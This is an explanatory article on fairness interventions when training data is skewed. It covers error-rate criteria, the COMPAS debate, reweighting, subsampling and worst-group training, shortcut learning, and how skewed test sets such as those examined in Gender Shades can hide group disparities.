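# Trade-offs in fairness interventions when training data is skewed

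## What does it mean for an AI system to be biased against a group?

Most AI systems learn from examples, and they often make more mistakes about groups whose examples were scarce, mislabelled or stereotyped. A face-recognition system may misidentify dark-skinned women more often than light-skinned men. An image generator may draw a man nearly every time someone asks for a chief executive. Developers try to correct such differences with fairness interventions, which are changes to the data, training, decision rule or prompt. These interventions can also shift errors onto other people, replace one kind of error with another, or worsen a bias that nobody was measuring.

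Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "bias" for results that are prejudicial, unjust, inaccurate or simply disparate between groups. Here, bias means only the last of these, a measured difference between groups in how a system treats them or how well it works for them, whether or not that difference is unjust.

### From examples to a decision

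To build a system that predicts from a medical record whether a patient has a certain disease, developers begin with training data, a collection of past records, each paired with a label that records whether the patient had the disease. A training program then adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce its errors on those cases. To check whether what the model learned carries over to new patients, the developers test it on evaluation data, which they have kept out of training. They use one part, the validation data, to choose between versions of the model and save the rest, the test data, for a final check. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that the people a system is used on may be quite different from the people in any of these datasets.

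Many systems compute a score that rises with the estimated chance that the answer is yes, then answer "yes" if the score is above a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), uses the body mass index as an example. The index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is the score, and 30 is the threshold in a rule that classifies everyone above it as at risk of diabetes. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so its errors can correlate with group membership even though no training took place.

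Raising a threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. The right setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both are equally harmful and the score is an accurate probability, a threshold of one half gives the fewest mistakes. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would set a higher threshold for approval.

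### Two kinds of error

Suppose two versions of the disease system each classify 200 patients, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 50 patients have the disease, so the base rate (the share of a group that truly belongs to the positive class) is 50% in both.

| System and group | Ill, answer "yes" | Ill, answer "no" | Well, answer "yes" | Well, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
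| System 1, group A | 32 | 18 | 2 | 48 |
| System 1, group B | 48 | 2 | 18 | 32 |
| System 2, group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| System 2, group B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly marks positive. Under System 1, that is 2 of the 50 well patients in group A, or 4%, and 18 of the 50 in group B, or 36%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses, which is 36% in group A and 4% in group B. Under System 2, all four rates are 20%. In face search, where police or a shop compare a photograph with a stored list, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that return a match.

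Both systems correctly classify 80 of every 100 patients in each group, so their accuracy is the same. Their error rates across all 200 patients are also the same, because each system misses 20 ill people and raises 20 false alarms. Only the breakdown by group shows that System 1 misses more than a third of the ill patients in group A and raises false alarms for more than a third of the well patients in group B. Which group is worse off depends on the disease. If a missed case is fatal and a false alarm leads to a blood test, group A is worse off. If a false alarm leads to surgery for a condition that would have cleared up anyway, group B is probably worse off.

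COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is close to System 1. In 2016 ProPublica reported that it was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but "in very different ways" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*). Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have a low-risk rating than Black defendants who did. Critics objected that ProPublica had set the high-risk threshold too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed 6,150 of the cases and found that a large gap remained at the higher threshold the critics preferred.

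### Three criteria of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of formal fairness criteria, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to three basic types. Each type requires some quantity to be the same in every group. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is the truth (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and Ŷ is the system's answer. The vertical bar means "given", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the system answers "yes" for a member of group a.

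Demographic parity requires that every group receive "yes" at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

System 1 fails this criterion, with 34% in group A and 66% in group B. The criterion protects each group's share of what the system gives out. It doesn't use the recorded outcomes, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the records. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to it. The first is that a lender could satisfy it by approving both groups at the same rate, even while choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other. The second is that when the groups differ in the proportion of people who would repay, the criterion rules out even a system that makes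 no mistakes.

Demographic parity can also be applied to generated content, where it requires groups to appear in outputs at a set share. A request for a picture of "a doctor" has no correct gender, so there is no error rate to compare, and the natural measure is the share of pictures that show women.

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same in every group:

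P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires a system to have the same error rates for each group, which protects the people being judged from bearing more than their share of the mistakes. A perfectly accurate system always meets this requirement. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, applies it only to cases where Y = 1, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Both versions depend heavily on Y, the recorded label. If the labels are themselves unjust or wrong, equal error rates measured against them are worth little.

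Predictive parity requires that a "yes" be correct equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Under System 1, a "yes" is correct for 32 of 34 patients in group A (94%) and 48 of 66 in group B (73%), so a doctor would be wrong to treat the two answers as equally reliable. Predictive parity requires a "yes" to be equally reliable in both groups, so that whoever acts on it can interpret it the same way. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes the two fairness criteria by whose choices are at stake, with predictive parity tending to matter more to the decision-maker and equal error rates to applicants. For example, a judge wants to know how often a high-risk rating proves right, while a defendant who has no intention of reoffending wants to know the chance of getting one anyway.

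COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity, which its maker cited in its defence, but it failed equalised odds. System 2 satisfies all three criteria, but only because the base rates in the example are equal. When base rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot achieve both predictive parity and equalised odds.

### Four kinds of skew

Data is skewed when groups differ in number, quality or labelling in ways that do not match the population or purpose the system serves. In the simplest case, a group has too few examples. For instance, a smile detector trained mostly on images of men misses more of women's smiles. This can happen even when the sample is representative. Suresh and Guttag note that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a random sample, which may be too little data for a model to learn from.

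Label bias is systematic error in the recorded answers that differs by group. It can arise when the labels are a proxy for what developers want to predict. For example, developers who want to predict crime usually have records of arrests, and a neighbourhood with more police will have more arrests for the same amount of crime. Label bias can affect the evaluation data as well as the training data.

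Poorer-quality records are a third kind. For conditions whose symptoms include self-reported pain, doctors more often misdiagnose women or fail to diagnose them, so women's records are a less accurate guide to their health. (Where the diagnosis is also the label, this overlaps with label bias.) Collecting enough data tends to average out random noise that affects everyone alike, but it does not remove noise that depends on the group.

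The last kind of skew is accidental association, a pattern in the data that has nothing to do with the task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, examined a collection of photographs of everyday activities in which the cook was a man in 33% of the cooking pictures and a woman in the rest. A model can use this association between cooking and women to guess a cook's sex when the picture is unclear. The model they trained on these pictures identified the cook as a man only 16% of the time. One kind of skew can also cause another. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an unrepresentative sample can create false correlations between a sensitive trait and other characteristics.

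The kind of bias matters because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who fixes a smile detector by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose model marks women down when rating job candidates also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve. Its labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

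Some experimental evidence supports giving more weight to the accuracy of labels than to the number of people from each group. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted seven datasets and measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that a model identifies. When they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely, the gap did not change significantly in five of eight comparisons. It narrowed in one and widened in two, with the largest increase in an income dataset, where the gap between men and women grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. When they instead changed positive labels to negative for members of the disadvantaged group, the gap grew in every dataset. Five of the seven datasets were tables of facts about people, such as income or criminal history, where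 a pattern learned from one group may work tolerably well for another. That assumption is weaker for photographs of faces.

### Where an intervention can act

Developers can intervene earliest in the data, by collecting more examples, giving some examples extra weight, correcting labels, or adding and removing records until the groups match. In AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), the computer scientist Bruno Scarone reports that balancing the outcomes in a COMPAS dataset exactly would take over 182,000 new records, though about 11,600 would come close. Deleting the column for sex or race usually fails, because other columns reveal it. Barocas and colleagues mention visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing were very slightly more common among American women than men. One such clue reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but many of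 them in a browsing history can identify it fairly well.

A second option is to change the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. Developers can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, so that training narrows the gap but makes the model somewhat less accurate. This lets them look for the best model that meets the criterion, but they need access to the raw data and the training process.

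Someone who has only the finished model can still adjust the threshold or the output. Setting a different threshold for each group can equalise error rates without retraining, but it openly treats people according to their group, which many object to. Zhao and colleagues instead revised the model's answers across the whole set of pictures to bring the ratio of men to women in each activity closer to that of the training data. The share of cooks identified as men rose from 16% to 20%. Their target was the 33% in the training photographs, so reaching it would have reproduced the original skew.

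With models that generate text or images, developers can intervene at two further points. They can alter the prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by adding words that ask for people of varied backgrounds. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on people's ratings of its outputs.

### Measured difference and injustice

None of these measurements can determine whether anyone has been wronged. Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The same gap in approval rates could come from a spiteful loan officer or from an inequality in wealth that the bank did not create, and all three criteria would give the same result in both cases. Barocas and colleagues regard this as a built-in limit of any criterion based only on the pattern of inputs, answers and outcomes. They discuss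 the moral grounds for objecting to such gaps in a separate chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*.

The principle of treating like cases alike does not settle which statistical criterion to use either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could mean that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that violating a criterion is evidence of unfairness and satisfying it is evidence of fairness, but that no criterion defines fairness because each has counterexamples.

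People may also not want a system to repeat a difference between groups, even when it is accurate. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in 5% of its results would have matched that share, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether it should. Google decided to show a higher proportion of women.

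## How does skewed training data lead to unequal error rates?

Ordinary training searches for the model settings that give the smallest average error over all the training examples. Every example counts once, so a group that supplies 90% of the examples has 90% of the weight in the average. Researchers measure how wrong a model is on each example with a formula called the loss. For two groups, A and B, training minimises

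L(θ) = p_A L_A(θ) + p_B L_B(θ)

where θ stands for the model's settings, L_A is the average loss on group A's examples and p_A is group A's share of the data. More groups simply add more terms. If the same settings are best for both groups, the shares make no difference. If the groups need different settings, the shares determine the compromise. At 90% and 10%, training will accept up to nine points of extra loss in group B to save one point in group A.

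### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a blood test gives each patient a score, and a system classifies the patient as ill if the score is above a threshold, t. In group A, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for well patients and 2 for ill patients. Group B naturally has more of the measured substance in the blood, so its scores have the same spread but run one point higher, with means of 1 and 3. Half of each group is ill, and group A makes up 90% of the data. Training can adjust only the threshold.

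If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the error rates are:

- Group A: false positive rate 1 − Φ(t), false negative rate Φ(t − 2)
- Group B: false positive rate 1 − Φ(t − 1), false negative rate Φ(t − 3)

Group A's error is lowest with a threshold of 1, halfway between its two means, and group B's is lowest with a threshold of 2. The overall error is lowest at about 1.08, so group B, which makes up 10% of patients, moves the threshold only 8% of the way from group A's best value to its own.

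| Rule | A, false positives | A, false negatives | B, false positives | B, false negatives | Mistakes per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (1.08) | 14.0% | 17.9% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 1,683 |
| Equal weight for each group (1.5) | 6.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 1,877 |
| Separate thresholds (1 and 2) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1,587 |

Under ordinary training, nearly half of the well patients in group B get a false alarm, compared with one in seven in group A. But ill patients in group B are the least likely to be misclassified, because the threshold is too low for their group and the model flags almost all of them.

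Giving the two groups equal weight moves the threshold to 1.5. Accuracy is then 81.2% in both groups, compared with 84.1% and 75.2% before, but their error rates still differ. The gap in false positive rates narrows from 33 percentage points to 24, while the gap in false negative rates widens from 15 to 24. Among 10,000 patients, the change prevents 80 false positives in group B and 330 in group A, where the number is higher only because the group is much larger. The system also misses 584 more ill patients in group A and 20 more in group B, so the harm from a change meant to help group B falls almost entirely on ill patients in group A.

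Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because it can only change which group the compromise favours. If the developers collected ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the threshold would stay at 1.08. Adding only group B patients until the groups were equal in size would move it to 1.5, as equal weighting does. Training on group B alone would move it to 2, and the system would miss half of the ill patients in group A. At any single threshold, group B's well patients get more false alarms than group A's because their scores are higher.

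Using a separate threshold for each group makes all four error rates equal and gives the fewest mistakes overall. The system needs each patient's group as an input, or some other input that reveals it. Ill patients in group B are still worse off than under ordinary training, because separate thresholds miss 15.9% of them instead of 2.7%.

### Bias, variance and noise

In the example, errors are unequal only because the model is too simple to suit both groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, show how to separate this cause from two others. Suppose developers drew many training sets of the same size from the same population and trained a model on each. For each patient, one answer would be the most common among these models.

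- Bias is the error that arises when this most common answer differs from the best possible answer given the available information. (This is the statistician's meaning of the word, and it has nothing to do with groups.)
- Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the most common answer, depending on which examples they happened to train on.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible answer would make.

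The gap between two groups is then

gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

The differences can have opposite signs, so large differences may cancel and leave only a small gap. In the blood-test example, the best possible rule misclassifies 15.9% of patients in each group, because the scores of ill and well people overlap. Ordinary training gives group B an error rate of 24.8%, and the additional 8.9 points are bias caused by the restriction to one threshold.

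More data reduces variance, which is usually largest for small groups because a model can easily mistake chance features of a few examples for a general pattern. It does little to reduce bias and nothing to reduce noise. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new information about each person. Chen and colleagues model each group's error as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples from that group and α, β and δ are constants fit to the data. The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is the bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data.

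In one study, a model used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed about 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating from how error rates changed with training set size, the researchers estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. Part of the remaining gap seemed to come from missing information. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The recorded facts may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, classifying managerial jobs more finely could help more than adding people to the dataset.

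Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model without new information can close the gap in error rates only by adding bias or variance. In practice this can mean deliberately making mistakes about the group that is easier to predict. This is a form of levelling down, because one group gets worse results and the other gets no better ones. They consider this hard to justify in medicine, and I think most patients would agree.

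The split is hard to measure. Developers can estimate variance by training on repeated random samples of their data, but noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible model, which developers usually don't have, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. Reducing one part of the error can also increase another. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose for both groups because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group.

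A group's share of the data also does not reliably predict how well a model will work for it. In the same paper, a model predicted from doctors' notes which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tested the question directly by fine-tuning trained models on data in which each group's share varied from none to all. It found existing explanations unreliable, including the assumption that under-represented groups gain from a larger share. A larger share can even do harm if the added examples are mislabelled, as Ceccon and colleagues found in some of their datasets.

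Errors can also differ between groups when the data is equally poor for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) considers a model that fits one straight line to two groups whose inputs contain the same amount of random noise. The noise flattens the line, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. Errors are larger for the group farther from that average, which tends to be the minority because the majority contributes most of the data.

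### Learned shortcuts

The blood-test system had only one input. A model that learns from photographs or text has thousands, and some of them are linked to the right answer only by accident. Relying on such a link is called learning a shortcut.

One standard test asks a model to tell whether a person is blond in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity images. The 162,770 training photographs include 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. A model that answered "not blond" for every man would be correct for about 98% of men but wrong for every blond man. Another test, Waterbirds, uses images of birds that researchers cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

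In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided each dataset into groups by label and shortcut feature, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 94.8% on CelebA and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The same models were at least 99.9% accurate in every group on the training images, so they had fit the rare cases but generalized poorly to new ones.

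Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, offer an explanation for why large models can rely more on shortcuts. A model large enough to fit every training example can use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, or it can use the real evidence and memorise the cases where that evidence is unclear. Training tends to favour whichever solution needs less memorising, which is the shortcut when exceptions are rare. In a simulation where 90% of the examples followed the shortcut, large models had a worst-group error of around 55%, while the best small model had 28.5%. When only half of the examples followed it, large models did better than small ones.

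An obvious remedy is to balance the data until the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, but developers can only balance what someone has labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used two collections of photographs: COCO, where the task is to name objects, and imSitu, where it is to name an activity. They removed images until men and women appeared about equally often with each object or activity. They then trained further models to guess a person's gender, either from the correct labels or from the original model's outputs. For a fair comparison, they added random mistakes to the labels to match the original model's accuracy. The difference in how accurately gender could be guessed from each measures how much the original model amplifies the link with gender.

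| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from model outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Model quality (F1 score, out of 100) | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

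After balancing, gender could be predicted from the labels only slightly better than chance, yet amplification hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled cues were responsible. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may associate children with cooking. Because children also appear more often with women, the model will tend to classify women as cooking even when the dataset contains equal numbers of male and female cooks.

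The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the guesses from model outputs used detailed scores, while those from labels used yes-or-no answers, which carry less information. The drawback of balancing is clearer, since it discarded nearly three-quarters of the COCO images and the model became much worse at its task. The researchers had more success when they left the data alone and penalised the model during training whenever another model could detect gender in the first model's internal representation of the picture. On COCO, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered the F1 score by only 1.2.

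### Reweighting, resampling and worst-group training

When developers do know the groups, they have three well-established ways to stop the largest from dominating.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by one divided by its group's share of the data. In the blood-test example, each patient in group A gets a weight of 1.11 and each patient in group B a weight of 10, so the groups contribute equally to the total. Developers often get the same effect by drawing examples from every group with equal probability, so the model sees the same few minority examples many times.

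Resampling changes the dataset itself. In its simplest form, subsampling, developers randomly discard examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then train as usual. On CelebA, this leaves four groups of 1,387 photographs each, or 3.4% of the data in total.

Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

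minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019 begins with an equal weight on every group. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Increase the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss is high.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

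Groups with high losses gain influence until the model improves on them. In the blood-test example, all three methods give a threshold of 1.5 because the model has only one number to adjust, but in large neural networks they can give quite different results. The 2019 paper compared two of them with ordinary training on CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a shortcut for recognising contradictions.

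| Average accuracy / worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Worst-group training raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting failed on MultiNLI, apparently because its fixed weights put too much emphasis on a rare group and too little on the others.

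These gains depended on regularisation, which means preventing the model from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance by stopping training early. Without extra regularisation, worst-group training on CelebA reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as ordinary training. A model that fits every example has a loss near zero in every group, so worst-group training has almost nothing left to improve. Regularisation alone did not help. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the model could no longer memorise the exceptions and got them wrong.

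Reweighting has the same weakness, but Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that subsampling does not. On CelebA, the best reweighted model was the smallest one they tried, with a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the error rose above 60% as models grew. A large model trained on the subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Discarding most of the majority makes a model less likely to use the shortcut, because a model that used it would have to memorise half of the remaining examples. Average error was higher with subsampling, at 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best model with ordinary training on all the photographs.

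### When rebalancing works

Later comparisons suggest that part of the improvement comes from how developers choose the final model. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. With this selection rule, ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the earlier study, and subsampling reached 89.1%. Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for worst-group training. When they chose models by average accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points. They concluded that knowing which group each example belongs to matters more for choosing a model than for training it.

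They also found that simple balancing falls short on MultiNLI, where worst-group training scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. They attribute this gap to the shortcut affecting only a small part of the data. Balancing removes the shortcut completely but loses much useful information, while worst-group training can make a milder correction. Balancing the answers without regard to groups was even riskier. Subsampling until each answer was equally common scored below ordinary training on average, perhaps because it could discard most of an already tiny group.

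Simple balancing has remained competitive. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for models that learn from several data sources, still recommends resampling and reweighting because they are fast and need little tuning. Recent work has focused more on how strong the correction should be. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) varied an exponent that sets how much extra weight small groups receive, with 1 as the standard amount. Accuracy on the worst-performing group peaked at about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA. Above those values, the model overfit the few minority examples and became less accurate on new ones.

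Other researchers have tried to train without group labels, which are expensive and, for traits like ethnicity, sometimes unavailable. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method for guessing which examples go against the shortcut and giving them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one or two points, even though the method flagged about twice as many examples as it should have. The gain is large, but the starting point was weak and the result comes from a single run on one dataset. Idrissi and colleagues got better results with ordinary training and careful selection.

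*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example by how well it matches a reference set, so it can also emphasise informative examples within the majority, such as birds on backgrounds that are part land and part water. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the method outperformed other methods that use group labels only in the validation data, and matched or beat several that use them throughout training.

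In all of these tests, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance, and in Waterbirds they created it themselves. A hospital or an employer rarely knows the shortcut beforehand, and it may have too few records from a small group to both train and test a model. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using such scarce records mainly for evaluation, but warn against using this as an excuse to stop collecting more.

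## What can a skewed evaluation set hide?

Suppose that 95% of the cases in a test set come from a group for which a system is wrong 1% of the time, and the other 5% come from a group for which it is wrong 20% of the time. The overall error is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

A developer could truthfully advertise a system as 98% accurate even if it gives wrong answers to one in five members of the smaller group. That average reliably predicts accuracy only for a population with the same mix of groups. In a city where the two groups were equal in size, the same system would be wrong 10.5% of the time.

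Developers also use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a skewed test set can lead them to release a worse product. Suppose they are considering two replacements for the current version:

| Version | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Average on the test set | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.0% | 20% | 1.95% | 10.5% |
| A | 0.5% | 28% | 1.88% | 14.3% |
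| B | 1.6% | 10% | 2.02% | 5.8% |

Version A has the lowest average error on the test set, so a developer who went by that score would release it, even though it is wrong about more than a quarter of the smaller group. Version B halves the smaller group's error, but its average error is higher because one point of error in the larger group counts as much as 19 points in the smaller one. Balanced training data would not prevent this, because the skew is in the test set. This is probably part of why choosing models by average accuracy worked so badly for Idrissi and colleagues.

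### Gender Shades

The best-known study of this problem is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). At the time, a standard test of face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Researchers had reported 97.35% accuracy on it in 2014 without breaking the figure down by race or sex.

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two newer benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, by skin type. The US government released IJB-A in 2015 and designed it to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, tests software that guesses a person's sex and age. Both consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a third, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

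| Benchmark | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The new benchmark used official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations tend towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three annotators labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The annotators used each person's name, title and appearance to label them as a man or a woman.

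In April and May 2017, the researchers tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft sold one, IBM another, and the Chinese company Megvii the third, Face++. The table shows the share of each group that each product misclassified. The last column, which is not from the study, applies these error rates to a test set with the same mix of people as IJB-A.

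| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Overall | Overall with IJB-A's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 5.1% |

On a test set with IJB-A's mix of groups, each product's overall error rate would be less than half its rate on the new benchmark, even though its error rate within each group would be the same.

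Breaking the results down by skin type alone would also have been misleading. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but more than a third of the women and almost none of the men.

Poorer photographs could have explained some of the difference, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members, and found the same pattern. Among the South African portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified none of the men or lighter-skinned women, but 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. They caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

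These results are often cited as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain the difference in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Software that guesses sex takes one photograph and assigns it to one of two built-in categories. Recognition software has no built-in categories for particular people. It turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers and reports a match if the similarity between the lists is above a threshold. A product could do badly at one task and well at the other.

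### The follow-up audit

The figures from 2017 are also out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap in error rate between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and no group's results got worse. Two companies outside the first study did about as badly as the original three had. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

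On this task, the companies narrowed the gap without worse measured results for anyone else. They didn't disclose exactly what they had changed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from new training data. They may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. The researchers had not shared the benchmark, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it.

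IBM's own test shows how the choice of cases can affect a result. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. In 2017 the software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so a rule like this would tend to remove the hardest cases from the group with the most errors. Raji and Buolamwini also excluded some cases, the photographs in which a product failed to find a face.

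### How many cases does a group need?

Even when developers report results for each group, a small group's result may be mostly chance. If a system is wrong about a share p of the n people tested, the standard error, which measures how much that share would typically vary from one sample to another, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The true error rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, a range called the 95% confidence interval. In a test set of 1,000 people with the mix from the start of this section, the smaller group has 50 people. If the system is wrong about 10 of them, the measured error rate is 20% and the interval runs from about 9% to 31%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many people.

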